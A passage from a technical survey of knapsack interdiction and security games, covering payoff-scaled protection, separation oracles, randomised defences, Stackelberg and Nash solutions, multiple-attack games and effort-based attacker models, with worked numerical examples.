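The defender can therefore add constraints one at a time, as in the cutting-plane method for whole removal, but each round now needs only a linear program. In the three-item instance, with profits (4, 3, 3), weights (4, 3, 2), removal costs (2, 1, 1), capacity 4 and budget 2, only single items fit. Starting with the constraint for item 1, the method takes three rounds:

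| Constraints for items | Best defence x | v | Attacker's best reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | item 2, worth 3 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.7, 0.6, 0) | 1.2 | item 3, worth 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (4/7, 3/7, 3/7) | 12/7 | any item, worth 12/7 |

The final defence makes all three items equally attractive. To confirm that no other defence does better, imagine an attacker who picks item 1 with probability 3/7 and items 2 and 3 with probability 2/7 each. Against any defence x, this attacker's expected gain is

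24/7 − (6/7)(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

The bracketed term is the amount the defender spends, which is at most 2, so the expected gain is at least 12/7. The best single item is worth at least this average.

Payoff-scaling also lets the defender reduce the attacker's gain with every unit of budget. With budgets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the attacker gains 4, 18/7, 12/7, 6/7 and 0, compared with 4, 4, 3, 3 and 0 under whole removal.

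Fischetti, Ljubić and colleagues, in *Interdiction Games and Monotonicity*, use the same constraints in an exact solver for whole removal. The cutting-plane loop that Caprara and colleagues tested solves a complete integer program before adding each constraint. Fischetti and colleagues also look for violated constraints at the fractional values of x that arise during the solve, which requires solving the attacker's problem with scaled profits. They proved that these constraints are valid for whole removal if the attacker can always drop items from a load and keep the rest. Their solver solved all 360 knapsack interdiction instances in their benchmark, including 27 whose optimal values had been unknown.

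The payoff-scaled value can be a very weak lower bound on the whole-removal value, though. Suppose there are n items, each of which is worth 1, fills the knapsack by itself and costs 1 to remove, and the budget is n − 1. Whole removal leaves one item and a gain of 1. Payoff-scaling can protect every item to the degree (n − 1)/n, which reduces the gain to 1/n.

### How far the complexity falls

The complexity of the payoff-scaled problem follows in a few steps from standard results. A separation oracle is a procedure that either confirms that a proposed solution satisfies every constraint or returns a constraint that it violates. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that a linear program with a polynomial-time separation oracle can be solved in polynomial time, even if it has exponentially many constraints. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) states the theorem in a convenient form.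 In the payoff-scaled problem, the attacker's best-response oracle checks the constraints that come from possible attacks, and checking the defender's budget takes one sum.

The table method finds the attacker's best load in about n·C steps. It works even if the scaled profits are fractions, because the columns of the table represent capacities. The payoff-scaled problem therefore has a pseudopolynomial algorithm, while whole removal has none unless P = NP.

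The problem is still NP-hard, because when B = 0 the defender can't protect anything and computing the value of the game means solving an ordinary knapsack problem. Deciding whether the defender can hold the attacker to at most t is coNP-complete. It is coNP-hard because, when B = 0, it means deciding whether no load is worth more than t. It is in coNP by the same argument as for weight-raising, because each load again gives one linear inequality in x. For whole removal, the same decision problem is Σ2p-complete, so continuous protection lowers the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, unless the hierarchy collapses.

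### Working with an approximate best response

A nearly exact best-response oracle is enough to find a nearly optimal defence. Chen and colleagues prove this for an oracle that always returns a load worth at least 1/ρ of the best one. They search over target values T, and for each T they look for a defence within the budget that keeps every load's value at or below T.

It uses the ellipsoid method, which starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain every possible defence and tests the defence x at its centre. There are three possible outcomes:

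- If x exceeds the budget or another limit on x, the search uses that constraint to cut away the part of the ellipsoid that violates it.
- If the oracle returns a load worth more than T, the search cuts with the constraint for that load. The cut is valid even if the oracle missed a better load, because a successful defence has to hold this load to T too.
- If x is within the limits and the oracle returns a load worth at most T, the search accepts x. The attacker's best load is then worth at most ρT.

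After each cut, the method encloses what remains in a smaller ellipsoid. If its volume becomes too small to contain a solution, the constraints collected so far prove that no defence achieves T. A binary search over T then narrows the gap between a ruled-out target and an accepted one. The optimum lies above the ruled-out target, so the accepted defence is within a factor ρ of optimal, apart from the small remaining gap.

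The three-item instance shows the effect of an oracle error. Let ρ = 1.1 and T = 1.6, which is below the optimum of about 1.714. The defence (0.56, 0.467, 0.413) uses the whole budget and leaves the items worth 1.76, 1.60 and 1.76. The oracle may return item 2, because 1.60 is within a factor 1.1 of 1.76. The search then accepts the target T, although no defence can reach it. But this defence still limits the attacker to 1.76, less than 3 per cent above the optimum.

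The defender can bring ρ as close to 1 as they like by using the FPTAS for the ordinary knapsack problem as the oracle. The payoff-scaled problem therefore has an FPTAS, whereas whole removal has none unless P = NP.

Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, prove a related result for games in which one player has n options and the other may have exponentially many. An oracle that is within a factor α of the second player's best response can be used to find strategies for both players that are within a factor α of optimal. In one of their examples, someone hides a bomb in one of n boxes, each with its own search cost. The searcher can open the boxes in n! orders, but given the probability that each box holds the bomb, the oracle can find the best order by sorting the boxes from highest to lowest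 probability per unit of search cost.

The ellipsoid method is too slow in practice, and Hellerstein and colleagues include it only for theoretical interest. Their practical algorithm gives each of the first player's n options a weight. In each round, the oracle finds the opponent's best response to the current weights, and the algorithm increases the weights of the options that do well against that response. Adding constraints one at a time is also practical for the payoff-scaled knapsack.

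Chen and colleagues use the fractional defence to find a whole removal. For a threshold α between 0 and 1, they remove every item with xᵢ ≥ α and leave the others unprotected. This multiplies the cost by at most 1/α, because no protection level rises by more than that factor. It multiplies the attacker's gain by at most 1/(1 − α), because each remaining item already yielded more than a fraction 1 − α of its profit. With α = ½, the defender spends at most twice the budget and the attacker gains at most twice the fractional optimum. In the three-item instance, this rule removes item 1, which is the best whole removal and stays within the budget, but in general the defender may have to exceed the budget.

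### Six versions of the same instance

Against a fractional attacker, the payoff-scaled problem needs no oracle. The pricing formula used for whole removal becomes

αC + Σ max(0, pᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − αwᵢ)

The defender minimises it over x and the price α together. Caprara and colleagues point out that moving the defender's variables into the profits avoids multiplying those variables by the prices. When x is continuous, the result is a linear program of ordinary size, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

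In the three-item instance, the best defence is (5/11, 5/11, 7/11), which costs exactly 2. It reduces the profits to 24/11, 18/11 and 12/11, so every item yields 6/11 per unit of weight. The attacker gets 4 × 6/11 = 24/11 from any load that fills the knapsack.

The attacker can secure the same amount against any defence within the budget by taking 6/11 of item 1 and 4/11 of each of the others. This load weighs 24/11 + 12/11 + 8/11 = 4, and its gain is

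48/11 − (12/11)(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

The bracket is again at most 2, so the gain is at least 24/11. Neither side can improve on this value.

The instance now has six values, all for a budget of 2:

| Protection | All-or-nothing attacker | Fractional attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole removal | 3 | 4 |
| Capping, in any amount | 0 | 4 |
| Payoff-scaling, in any amount | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | 24/11 ≈ 2.18 |

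The 0 is only a quirk of the capping formula. Against a fractional attacker, payoff-scaling is at least as strong as capping for every x, because the attacker can match any payoff-scaling gain under capping with less capacity, by taking only the unprotected share of each item.

### Protection as a chance of removal

A defender who can only remove whole items can still achieve 12/7 on average by using the hidden random draw from the start of the report, which removes item 1 with probability 4/7 and items 2 and 3 together with probability 3/7. Each option uses 2 units of the budget, so the defender never exceeds it. On average, item 1 is then worth 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, and items 2 and 3 are each worth 3 × 4/7 = 12/7.

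Here xᵢ is the probability that the defender removes item i. The expected gain from load y is Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)yᵢ, as under payoff-scaling. It depends only on each item's removal probability, called its marginal probability. Whether the defender tends to remove two items together makes no difference, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

This reading requires an attacker who knows the odds but must choose a load before learning the draw. A removed item must also use up capacity if the attacker chose it, as a burglar loses time opening a safe that turns out to be empty. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), the defender similarly draws a complete network-monitoring configuration within its resource limits before each interaction, and the benefit depends on the attacker not seeing the current draw.

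If the attacker does see the draw, randomising is harmful. In the example, the attacker gets 3 when the defender removes item 1 and 4 when the defender removes either of the other two. The average is 24/7, or about 3.43, which is worse for the defender than always removing item 1. No lottery can beat the best single removal against such an attacker, because an average is never lower than its smallest term.

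The defender must also care about expected damage. In each draw in the example, the defender can still lose 3 or 4 if the attacker happens to choose an item that remains. A defender who could not survive a loss of 4 may prefer to remove item 1 every time.

### When a lottery can produce the probabilities

A set of removal probabilities x comes from a lottery over removals within the budget only if x is a weighted average of those removals, meaning that it lies in their convex hull. The defence (4/7, 3/7, 3/7) qualifies because it equals 4/7 of (1, 0, 0) plus 3/7 of (0, 1, 1).

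No lottery over removals within the budget can produce the best defence against a fractional attacker, (5/11, 5/11, 7/11). Removing items 1 and 3 together costs 3, which exceeds the budget, so every such lottery has x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1. In this defence the sum is 12/11. Its average cost is 2, so a defender who could overspend on some days could achieve it by drawing each item independently. If the budget must hold every day, the best lottery removes item 1 with probability 2/5 and items 2 and 3 together with probability 3/5. A fractional attacker then gets 2.4. The attacker can guarantee this amount by taking 3/5 of item 1 and 4/5 of item 3, because each part is worth 2.4 and the defender cannot remove both items within the budget.

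The difficulty disappears if every removal costs 1 and the budget B is a whole number. Any x with entries between 0 and 1 that add up to at most B then gives the removal probabilities of some lottery. The defender can build this lottery by laying segments of lengths x₁, x₂ and so on end to end along a line, starting at 0. The defender then picks a point uniformly at random between 0 and 1, marks B points spaced 1 unit apart starting from it, and removes the items whose segments contain a marked point. Since no segment is longer than 1, segment i contains at most one marked point, and it contains one with probability xᵢ. With three items and two removals, for example, the defender can remove each item with probability 2/3.

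With unequal costs, the defender needs an algorithm that keeps x inside the convex hull of the removals within budget. Finding the removal within budget that maximises any given weighted total is a knapsack problem with costs c and budget B. Solving this problem is enough to test whether x lies in the hull, by the equivalence between optimisation and separation that Xu cites. Combining this test with the attacker's best-response oracle gives the best lottery in time polynomial in the sizes of B and C. Xu also states that any point in the hull is a weighted average of at most n + 1 removals, and that a polynomial-time separation oracle is enough to find them. The defender needs this theorem to put the result into practice.

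### Randomised interdiction on networks

Researchers had studied random removal on networks long before knapsack interdiction. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, Washburn and Wood (1995) consider an evader who crosses a network while an interdictor inspects one link. Their application is drug smuggling by river, road and air in Latin America and the Caribbean. Each link has a known probability of detection if the interdictor is there when the evader passes. Both players randomise, and the evader may have exponentially many paths to choose from.

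The problem nevertheless has a polynomial-time solution based on network flows. With only one inspection point, the evader's risk on a path is the sum of the risks on its links. An evader who knows the inspection odds can therefore find the best path by solving a shortest-path problem in which each link's length is its risk.

Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, study an interdictor who removes Γ links to reduce the flow through a network. The flow player knows the probability of each possible removal but not which one will be chosen. They prove that the best fixed removal lets through at most Γ + 1 times as much flow as the best random one, and that this bound is tight.

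The example has two stages. The first has K small links that carry one unit each, and the second has Γ + 1 large links of unlimited capacity. Suppose K = 300 and Γ = 2. The best fixed removal cuts two small links and leaves a flow of 298, because cutting two large links would leave a third that can carry everything. A random removal cuts two of the three large links, so that each survives with probability 1/3. The flow player has to divide the 300 units among the large links before knowing which one survives, so on average only 100 units get through.

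Bertsimas and colleagues also prove that an interdictor who randomises does as well as one who sees the planned flow before choosing which links to remove. Similarly, the fractional knapsack attacker above can announce a load of 3/5 of item 1 and 4/5 of item 3 and still secure 12/5, the value of the defender's best lottery. An all-or-nothing attacker would have to randomise to protect a plan in this way, since the defender can remove any single announced item.

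Randomisation does not always make the computation easy. In the main version of the network problem, the flow player can reroute material within the planned link capacities after the interdictor removes links. Computing the value is then strongly NP-hard in general, though it takes polynomial time for any fixed Γ. If the flow player has to fix paths in advance, the problem is NP-hard even for Γ = 2. Losing two links on the same path does no more damage than losing one, so the marginal probabilities no longer determine the expected flow, and the interdictor also has to decide which links to remove together.

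A similar complication arises in *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints* (Wang and Wang, 2026). The attacker chooses points in a network and gains the value of every link that touches at least one attacked, unprotected point. A link counts only once even if both its ends are attacked and unprotected, so the gain again depends on which points the defender protects together. Finding the attacker's best response is also NP-hard.

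Wang and Wang replace the attacker's true gain with a substitute that depends only on the marginal probabilities, and obtain a defence within a factor of 2 of optimal in polynomial time. A factor of 2 is plausible because counting a link once for each end at most doubles its value, and the resulting total depends only on the marginal probabilities.

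## How do security games use continuous coverage?

A security game uses the random protection described above. The defender has fewer guards than targets and decides how likely each target is to have one. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day, and then strikes. In the standard version the attacker strikes only one target, which is much simpler than packing a knapsack. But the two players may value the targets differently, which causes difficulties that knapsack interdiction does not have.

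### Targets, guards and four payoffs

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give the standard definition. There are n targets and K resources, such as guards, patrols or checkpoints. In the simplest case each resource protects one target, and a second resource on the same target adds nothing. The coverage xᵢ is the probability that target i has protection. Each target has four payoffs:

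- The attacker gets Aᵢ from striking it unprotected and aᵢ from striking it protected.
- The defender gets dᵢ if the attacker strikes it unprotected and Dᵢ if the attacker strikes it protected.

Protection must hurt the attacker and help the defender, so Aᵢ > aᵢ and Dᵢ > dᵢ. Targets that the attacker leaves alone add nothing to either player's payoff. On average, an attack on target i is worth (1 − xᵢ)Aᵢ + xᵢaᵢ to the attacker and (1 − xᵢ)dᵢ + xᵢDᵢ to the defender.

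| Knapsack interdiction | Standard security game |
| --- | --- |
| item | target |
| removal x, either 0 or 1 | coverage x, anything from 0 to 1 |
| removal costs c and budget B | cost 1 per target and a budget of K |
| profit p of an item that stays | attacker's payoff Aᵢ |
| nothing from a removed item | attacker's payoff aᵢ, often a penalty |
| weights w and capacity C | weight 1 per target and a capacity of 1 |
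| defender loses what the attacker gains | separate payoffs dᵢ and Dᵢ |

If aᵢ = 0, the attacker's expected payoff is Aᵢ(1 − xᵢ), so coverage acts as payoff-scaling protection. In the three-item instance, only one item fits in the knapsack at a time, so the instance then differs from a standard security game only in its unequal removal costs.

In some security games, the players' interests are exactly opposed. Xu gives the example of ticket inspections on a metro, where the operator gains any fine a fare dodger pays and loses any fare left unpaid. In counter-terrorism, the two sides' interests are usually not exact opposites. An attacker may care about propaganda value or the cost of mounting the attack, which may not matter much to the defender.

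Police at Los Angeles airport have used security games to place checkpoints and dog teams, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used them to assign marshals to flights. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the games to allocate oversight of AI systems, for example by deciding which training feedback to audit and which uses of a model most need reviewers. The paper is a research proposal without experiments, and it lists open problems such as how to estimate the payoffs.

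### Solving the game when the attacker strikes once

Suppose the defender has one guard for the three targets. The attacker gains 4, 3 or 3 from attacking the first, second or third target if it is unprotected, and nothing if it is protected. The defender loses 4, 1 or 10 respectively if the attack succeeds, and nothing if it fails.

The general method solves one linear program for each target. The program for target 2 assumes that the attacker will strike target 2 and finds the coverage that minimises the defender's loss, on condition that no other target is more attractive to the attacker:

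minimise 1 − x₂ subject to 3(1 − x₂) ≥ 4(1 − x₁), 3(1 − x₂) ≥ 3(1 − x₃), x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

The programs for targets 1 and 3 have the same form. The defender solves all three and uses the coverage from the one with the smallest loss. This works because the defender's loss is linear in the coverage as long as the attacker's target stays the same.

A faster algorithm, ORIGAMI, lowers the attacker's best payoff step by step. Kiekintveld and colleagues published it in 2009, and *Security Games* (Korzhyk, 2013) describes it. The algorithm starts with no coverage, so the attacker's best payoff is 4, from target 1. Covering target 1 with probability 1/4 reduces this to 3, which makes all three targets equally attractive. The algorithm then has to raise coverage on all three together. Lowering their common payoff by 1 would take 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/12 of a guard, but only 3/4 of the guard is left,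 so the payoff falls by another 9/11.

| Guard used so far | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Attacker's best payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 1/4, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 5/11, 3/11, 3/11 | 24/11 ≈ 2.18 |

This procedure finds the best coverage even though it ignores the defender's own losses. The defender wants as much coverage as possible on whichever target the attacker will strike. More coverage makes that target less attractive, so the defender can add it without diverting the attack only if every other target becomes less attractive too. Maximising coverage on the attacked target therefore also minimises the attacker's best payoff, although the defender does not care about that payoff in itself. In the example, all three linear programs return the same coverage.

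*Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) reports that later algorithms need only about n log n steps, or about n if protected targets give the attacker nothing.

### When the attacker is indifferent

At the best coverage, the attacker expects 24/11 from every target. The defender's expected loss depends heavily on which one the attacker picks:

| Target struck | Attacker's payoff | Defender's loss |
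| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 7.27 |

Ties are harmless in knapsack interdiction, but in this security game a tiny change in coverage can move the attack from target 2 to target 3 and make the loss ten times as large.

The usual solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers. In the example, that is target 2, and the defender loses 0.73. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the defender can generally get almost the same result without this assumption. If the defender moves 0.01 of coverage from target 2 to the other two targets, half to each, target 2 becomes the attacker's only best choice and the defender's loss rises only to 0.74.

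The defender needs this assumption to achieve a loss of exactly 8/11. Without it, they could only get arbitrarily close, because the attacker might pick target 3 at the exact tie. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* proves that a game with an unfavourable tie-breaking rule may have no best random defence, although one always exists under the favourable rule. In bilevel optimisation, the unfavourable rule is called the pessimistic convention and the favourable rule the optimistic convention. Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use the optimistic convention in the modelling software they present in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*.

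Errors in the payoffs are a more serious problem than ties. If the attacker really values target 3 at 3.1, the attacker chooses it under both the exact solution and the solution with 0.01 moved. Moving 0.02 keeps the attack on target 2, at a loss of 0.75. The defender in this example can therefore avoid a loss of more than 7 by giving up about 0.02, but only by adding a margin that the exact solution does not include.

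### When the attacker isn't watching

An attacker may be unable to observe the coverage, for instance because the guards are undercover. The players then effectively move at the same time, and the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The attacker then has the harder task of working out the coverage from the defender's payoffs.

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that a defender facing a single attack often doesn't need to know whether the attacker will observe the defender's strategy before attacking. If a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group, every best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

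In the example, the equilibrium coverage is again 5/11, 3/11 and 3/11. The attacker strikes the targets with probabilities 5/27, 20/27 and 2/27, so guarding any target prevents the same expected loss, since 4 × 5/27, 1 × 20/27 and 10 × 2/27 are all equal. The defender expects to lose 40/27 (about 1.48). This is about twice the loss of 0.73 against an attacker who observes the coverage first, because the defender can then steer the attack to the target where an attack does the least damage.

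### Several attacks at once

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Mumbai in 2008 hit several places at the same time. To model such attacks, we can let the attacker strike k different targets, with the payoffs added together. In knapsack terms, every target weighs 1 and the capacity is k. If the players' interests are exactly opposed, the earlier convexity argument still gives a polynomial-time algorithm, because the attacker's best response is to take the k most attractive targets.

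With other payoffs, minimising the attacker's gain may no longer be the right aim. Suppose there are only targets 1 and 3 from the example, and the attacker can strike both and will do so wherever the guard stands. Guarding target 1 reduces the attacker's gain the most, by 4 instead of 3, but the defender then loses 10, compared with only 4 when target 3 is guarded.

In 2011, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr showed in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* that when the attacker has multiple resources, a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game can be computed in polynomial time, but finding the best commitment is NP-hard. In general two-player games given as a table of payoffs, by contrast, the best commitment can be found in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding a Nash equilibrium.

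Their algorithm for the equilibrium starts with no guards and adds them gradually, keeping the players in equilibrium at each step. Korzhyk works through a game with four targets, two attacks and three guards. The attacker gets 5, 4, 3 and 2 from targets 1 to 4 when they are unprotected. When they are protected, the attacker gets 1 from target 2 and nothing from the others. Protecting an attacked target is worth 1, 2, 3 and ½ to the defender, in the same order.

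With no guards, the attacker strikes targets 1 and 2. The algorithm assigns the first third of a guard to target 2, where it helps the defender more. This lowers the attacker's payoff there from 4 to 3, the same as at target 3. More coverage on target 2 would make the attacker switch to target 3, so the algorithm instead shifts attack probability from target 2 to target 3 until target 2 has 3/5 and target 3 has 2/5. Protecting either is then worth 6/5 to the defender, and the algorithm can increase coverage on both together.

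After eleven such phases, all three guards are in use. The coverage of the four targets is about 0.81, 1, 0.68 and 0.52, and their attack probabilities are 0.3, 1, 0.1 and 0.6. The attacker always strikes target 2, although it always has a guard, because it yields 1 even when guarded, slightly more than the others yield on average.

Each phase moves at least one target forward through a fixed sequence of seven states, so n targets need at most 6n phases and about n² steps. A game may have several equilibria, but Korzhyk and his co-authors proved that they are interchangeable. If the defender plays a strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker plays a strategy from another, the result is still an equilibrium, so the defender cannot pick the wrong one.

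### The knapsack inside the best commitment

The proof that commitment is NP-hard turns an ordinary knapsack problem into a security game. It scales the weights so that the capacity is 1 and makes each of the k items a target, which gives the attacker wᵢ if unprotected and wᵢ − 1 if protected. With coverage xᵢ, the attacker's expected payoff is wᵢ − xᵢ. If the attacker strikes the target, the defender loses the item's value vᵢ, whether or not the target is protected. There are also k dummy targets worth nothing to either player. The attacker has k attacks and the defender has one guard.

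The attacker strikes every real target that still offers a positive payoff and uses any remaining attacks on dummies. To deter an attack on target i, the defender must cover it with probability wᵢ. Less coverage achieves nothing, and any more is wasted. Since the total coverage is at most 1, the defender faces the knapsack problem of choosing the set of targets with the highest total value whose weights wᵢ sum to at most 1.

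The attacker's knapsack in the three-item instance, with weights (4, 3, 2), values (4, 3, 3) and capacity 4, gives the following game:

| Target | Attacker's payoff, unprotected | Attacker's payoff, protected | Defender's loss if struck | Coverage that deters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none needed |

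Coverage of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves all three real targets worth striking, and the defender loses 10. The guard can deter only one attack, since deterring any two would take total coverage of more than 1. The defender does best by guarding target 1 all the time, which reduces the loss to 6.

The favourable tie-breaking rule matters more here than it did with a single attack. Attacking target 1 under full coverage gives the attacker exactly 0, the same as attacking a dummy, and the defender has no extra coverage to break the tie. If the attacker struck target 1 anyway, the defender would do better to deter target 2 or 3 instead, using slightly more coverage than the table requires, and would lose 7 rather than 6.

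The proof starts from the ordinary knapsack problem, so it shows only weak NP-hardness. Korzhyk also reports a pseudopolynomial algorithm for games in which, as here, protection does not change the defender's loss from an attack. The problem is hard only when the number of attacks grows with the number of targets. With 50 targets and 2 attacks, the defender can solve one linear program for each of the 1,225 possible pairs of targets, but with 25 attacks there are more than 10¹⁴ possible sets.

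Clanin and Bhattacharya adapt the construction to a defender who can also alter the attacker's payoffs before the game, for example by making a target look more vulnerable than it is. Each payoff can take one of two values, which correspond to two possible weights for each item. They conclude that choosing the payoffs is also weakly NP-hard. In the construction, the defender always prefers the lower weight because deterrence then takes fewer resources, so the difficulty comes entirely from the remaining commitment problem. For Nash equilibria, they give a pseudopolynomial algorithm for choosing the payoffs, provided that the ranges of possible payoffs for different targets do not overlap.

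### When the defender's own choice is hard

In the standard game, the defender can guard any K targets at the same time, but real resources are less flexible. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so each marshal covers a set of flights, called a schedule. Suppose six flights form two groups of three, and a marshal can cover any two flights in the same group. With three marshals, the total capacity is six flights, but one group gets at most one marshal, so at least one flight in that group is always unprotected.

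Korzhyk determined how much harder schedules make the defender's problem when the attacker strikes once. If all resources are interchangeable, the best commitment can be found in polynomial time when each schedule has at most two targets, but finding it is NP-hard with three. If different resources can cover different schedules, finding it is NP-hard even with two. The proof for three targets uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a given list of triples cover every element of a set exactly once. Each triple becomes a schedule, and the defender has just enough resources for an exact cover. The attacker's best payoff is 0 if such a cover exists and positive otherwise.

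Xu proved a general rule behind such results. For any family of feasible sets, solving the single-attack game and finding the defender's best pure response to given attack probabilities are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. That response is the feasible set of targets whose protection is worth most in total. The rule holds whether solving the game means finding the best strategy for the defender to commit to or the Nash equilibrium that is best or worst for the defender, and it still holds when the players' interests are exactly opposed.

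Because optimisation and separation are equivalent, as described earlier, a fast method for finding the best pure response is enough to solve the game's linear programs. To show the reverse, we can reuse the payoffs from the knapsack construction, where the attacker gets wᵢ for hitting an unprotected target and wᵢ − 1 for a protected one. A single-strike attacker then has no profitable attack exactly when the defender can cover every target i with probability at least wᵢ. By solving the game, we can therefore determine which coverage probabilities the defender can achieve, which is enough to find the best pure response.

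If protecting target i costs cᵢ and the defender has a budget B each day, finding the defender's best pure response is a knapsack problem. By Xu's theorem, the game is then NP-hard, even though it is zero-sum and the attacker picks only one target.

The intrusion-detection game has the same kind of difficulty. Its defender buys sensors for the links of a network within a budget, and its attacker chooses routes to valuable targets. The technical report proves that finding the best random deployment is NP-hard, by a reduction from the 0-1 knapsack problem. In that reduction the attacker always has a single best response, so the hardness does not come from ties. Even finding the attacker's best single route against a random deployment is NP-hard, because sensors on different links depend on the same draw, so a route's risk is no longer a simple sum over its links. A heuristic still did well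 on instances small enough to check by listing every strategy, where the defender's payoff differed from the reference solution by an average of 0.43 per cent on a normalised scale.

### Coverage that works only above a threshold

A defender can also face a knapsack problem when all guards are alike, if protection has no effect below a certain level. Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024), in *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*, study an administrator who sends R inspectors to different locations and fines people who break the rules there. People at each location decide for themselves whether to break the rules, so there are many small attackers instead of one who picks a target. They stop once the risk of a fine outweighs the benefit.

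Finding the allocation with the highest payoff is NP-hard, but a greedy rule achieves at least half of that payoff. With R + 1 inspectors, the greedy rule also does at least as well as the best allocation of R inspectors, so hiring one more inspector can replace the search for the best allocation.

The reason is easiest to see if the administrator gains only from complete deterrence. Suppose the thresholds are 1, 3/4 and 1/2 and the gains are 4, 3 and 3, as in the game above. The greedy rule takes locations in order of gain per unit of coverage, so it starts with location 3, which leaves half an inspector, too little for either of the others. As with Dantzig's rule, the locations taken so far plus the next one are worth at least as much as the best allocation, so either the locations taken or the next one alone must be worth at least half as much. The next location needs at most one inspector,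 because coverage never exceeds 1, so one extra inspector is enough to include it. In the example, the best allocation of one inspector gains 4, and the greedy rule with two inspectors gains 7.

Jalota and colleagues also study how an administrator can maximise revenue from fines. This problem is easy if everyone at a location has the same incentives, and NP-hard if their incentives differ. In a case study of parking enforcement at Stanford University, their algorithms raised permit earnings by more than $300,000 a year, or about 2 per cent, over the existing policy.

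### Targets that depend on each other

All the games so far add up the values of the targets struck. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, use a network of 20 nodes to show how misleading this can be. They value a network by squaring the number of nodes in each connected part and adding the results, so the intact network is worth 400. Removing node 1 or node 2 alone leaves 19 connected nodes, worth 361, for a loss of 39. Removing both leaves two separate parts of 9 nodes each, worth 162 together, so the loss is 238, whereas adding the two separate losses would give 78. Removing node 3 or node 4 alone causes a loss of 75, and removing both causes a loss of 142, slightly less than the sum of 150.

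Suppose the defender can protect one of these two pairs and the players' interests are opposed. A defender who adds up the individual losses protects nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.34, but should use 0.63 based on the true losses. An attacker who strikes nodes 1 and 2 gains about 157 on average when the probability is 0.34, but at most 89 when it is 0.63.

Wang and Shroff extend Xu's equivalence to such games. Solving the game is still as hard as finding the defender's best pure response, but that response must now account for the value of protecting groups of targets together. This often makes it much harder to find, even when the defender may protect any K targets. Some cases remain easy, including certain games on trees and sparse networks.

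Clanin and Bhattacharya suggest replacing a non-additive game with the nearest additive one, which they find by a least-squares fit to the values of all sets the attacker could strike. They tested this on a power grid where the attacker cuts transmission lines. The true value of the game was about 15.1. Adding up the damage from each line on its own gave 20.6 (36 per cent too high), and the nearest additive game gave 17.8 (18 per cent too high).

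## What changes when the attacker chooses how much effort to spend?

The attackers in the games so far choose which targets to hit, but real attackers also choose how hard to hit each one. A burglar can spend ten minutes on a lock or an hour, and a gang of fraudsters can build ten fake bank websites or a thousand. To model this, give each target i a value vᵢ, which plays the role of an item's profit. The attacker puts effort eᵢ into target i and has C units of effort in total. The defender puts defence dᵢ into it and has B units in total. A success function s(e, d) gives the chance that the attack succeeds, or the share of the target's value that the attacker gets. It rises with effort and falls with defence. The attacker's problem is to

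maximise Σ vᵢ s(eᵢ, dᵢ) subject to Σ eᵢ ≤ C

and the defender wants this maximum to be as small as possible.

How s depends on effort determines how hard the attacker's reply is to compute, and how it depends on defence determines whether the defender's problem is convex. In a small example that shows the differences, two targets are worth 4 and 1, the defender has 2 units of defence, and the attacker has 1 unit of effort.

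### Success in proportion to effort

Suppose d units of effort make success certain and less effort gives a proportional chance, so s = e/d, up to 1. The attacker then faces a fractional knapsack problem in which the defence is the weight, and Dantzig's rule solves it. If the defender splits the defence equally, the attacker puts all the effort into target 1 and gets 4. If the defender splits it in proportion to value, as (1.6, 0.4), both targets yield 2.5 per unit of effort, so the attacker gets 2.5. This is the adversarial knapsack of Thakoor and colleagues, whose proportional rule came up under weight-raising protection.

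(The name has a second meaning. Goohs, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations*, use it for a game in which a defender picks software flaws to patch while an attacker picks flaws to exploit. Each player solves a separate knapsack problem, and their best responses to each other eventually go round in a cycle.)

Thakoor and colleagues point out that their attacker's capacity constraint, Σ wᵢyᵢ ≤ C, multiplies the defender's variables by the attacker's, which makes the two-level problem harder to handle than knapsack interdiction. Replacing wᵢyᵢ with the effort eᵢ removes the product from the constraint, but the defender's variable then appears as a denominator in the objective.

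The defender's problem is also not convex. Take two targets worth 1 each, with the same budgets as before. If the defender puts the whole budget on one target, the attacker takes the undefended target without effort and half of the defended one, for a total of 1.5. An equal split limits the attacker to 1. The defence halfway between these, (0.5, 1.5), gives the attacker 1.33, which is more than the average of 1.25. The proportional rule is still optimal, because its proof is based on comparing averages and doesn't rely on convexity.

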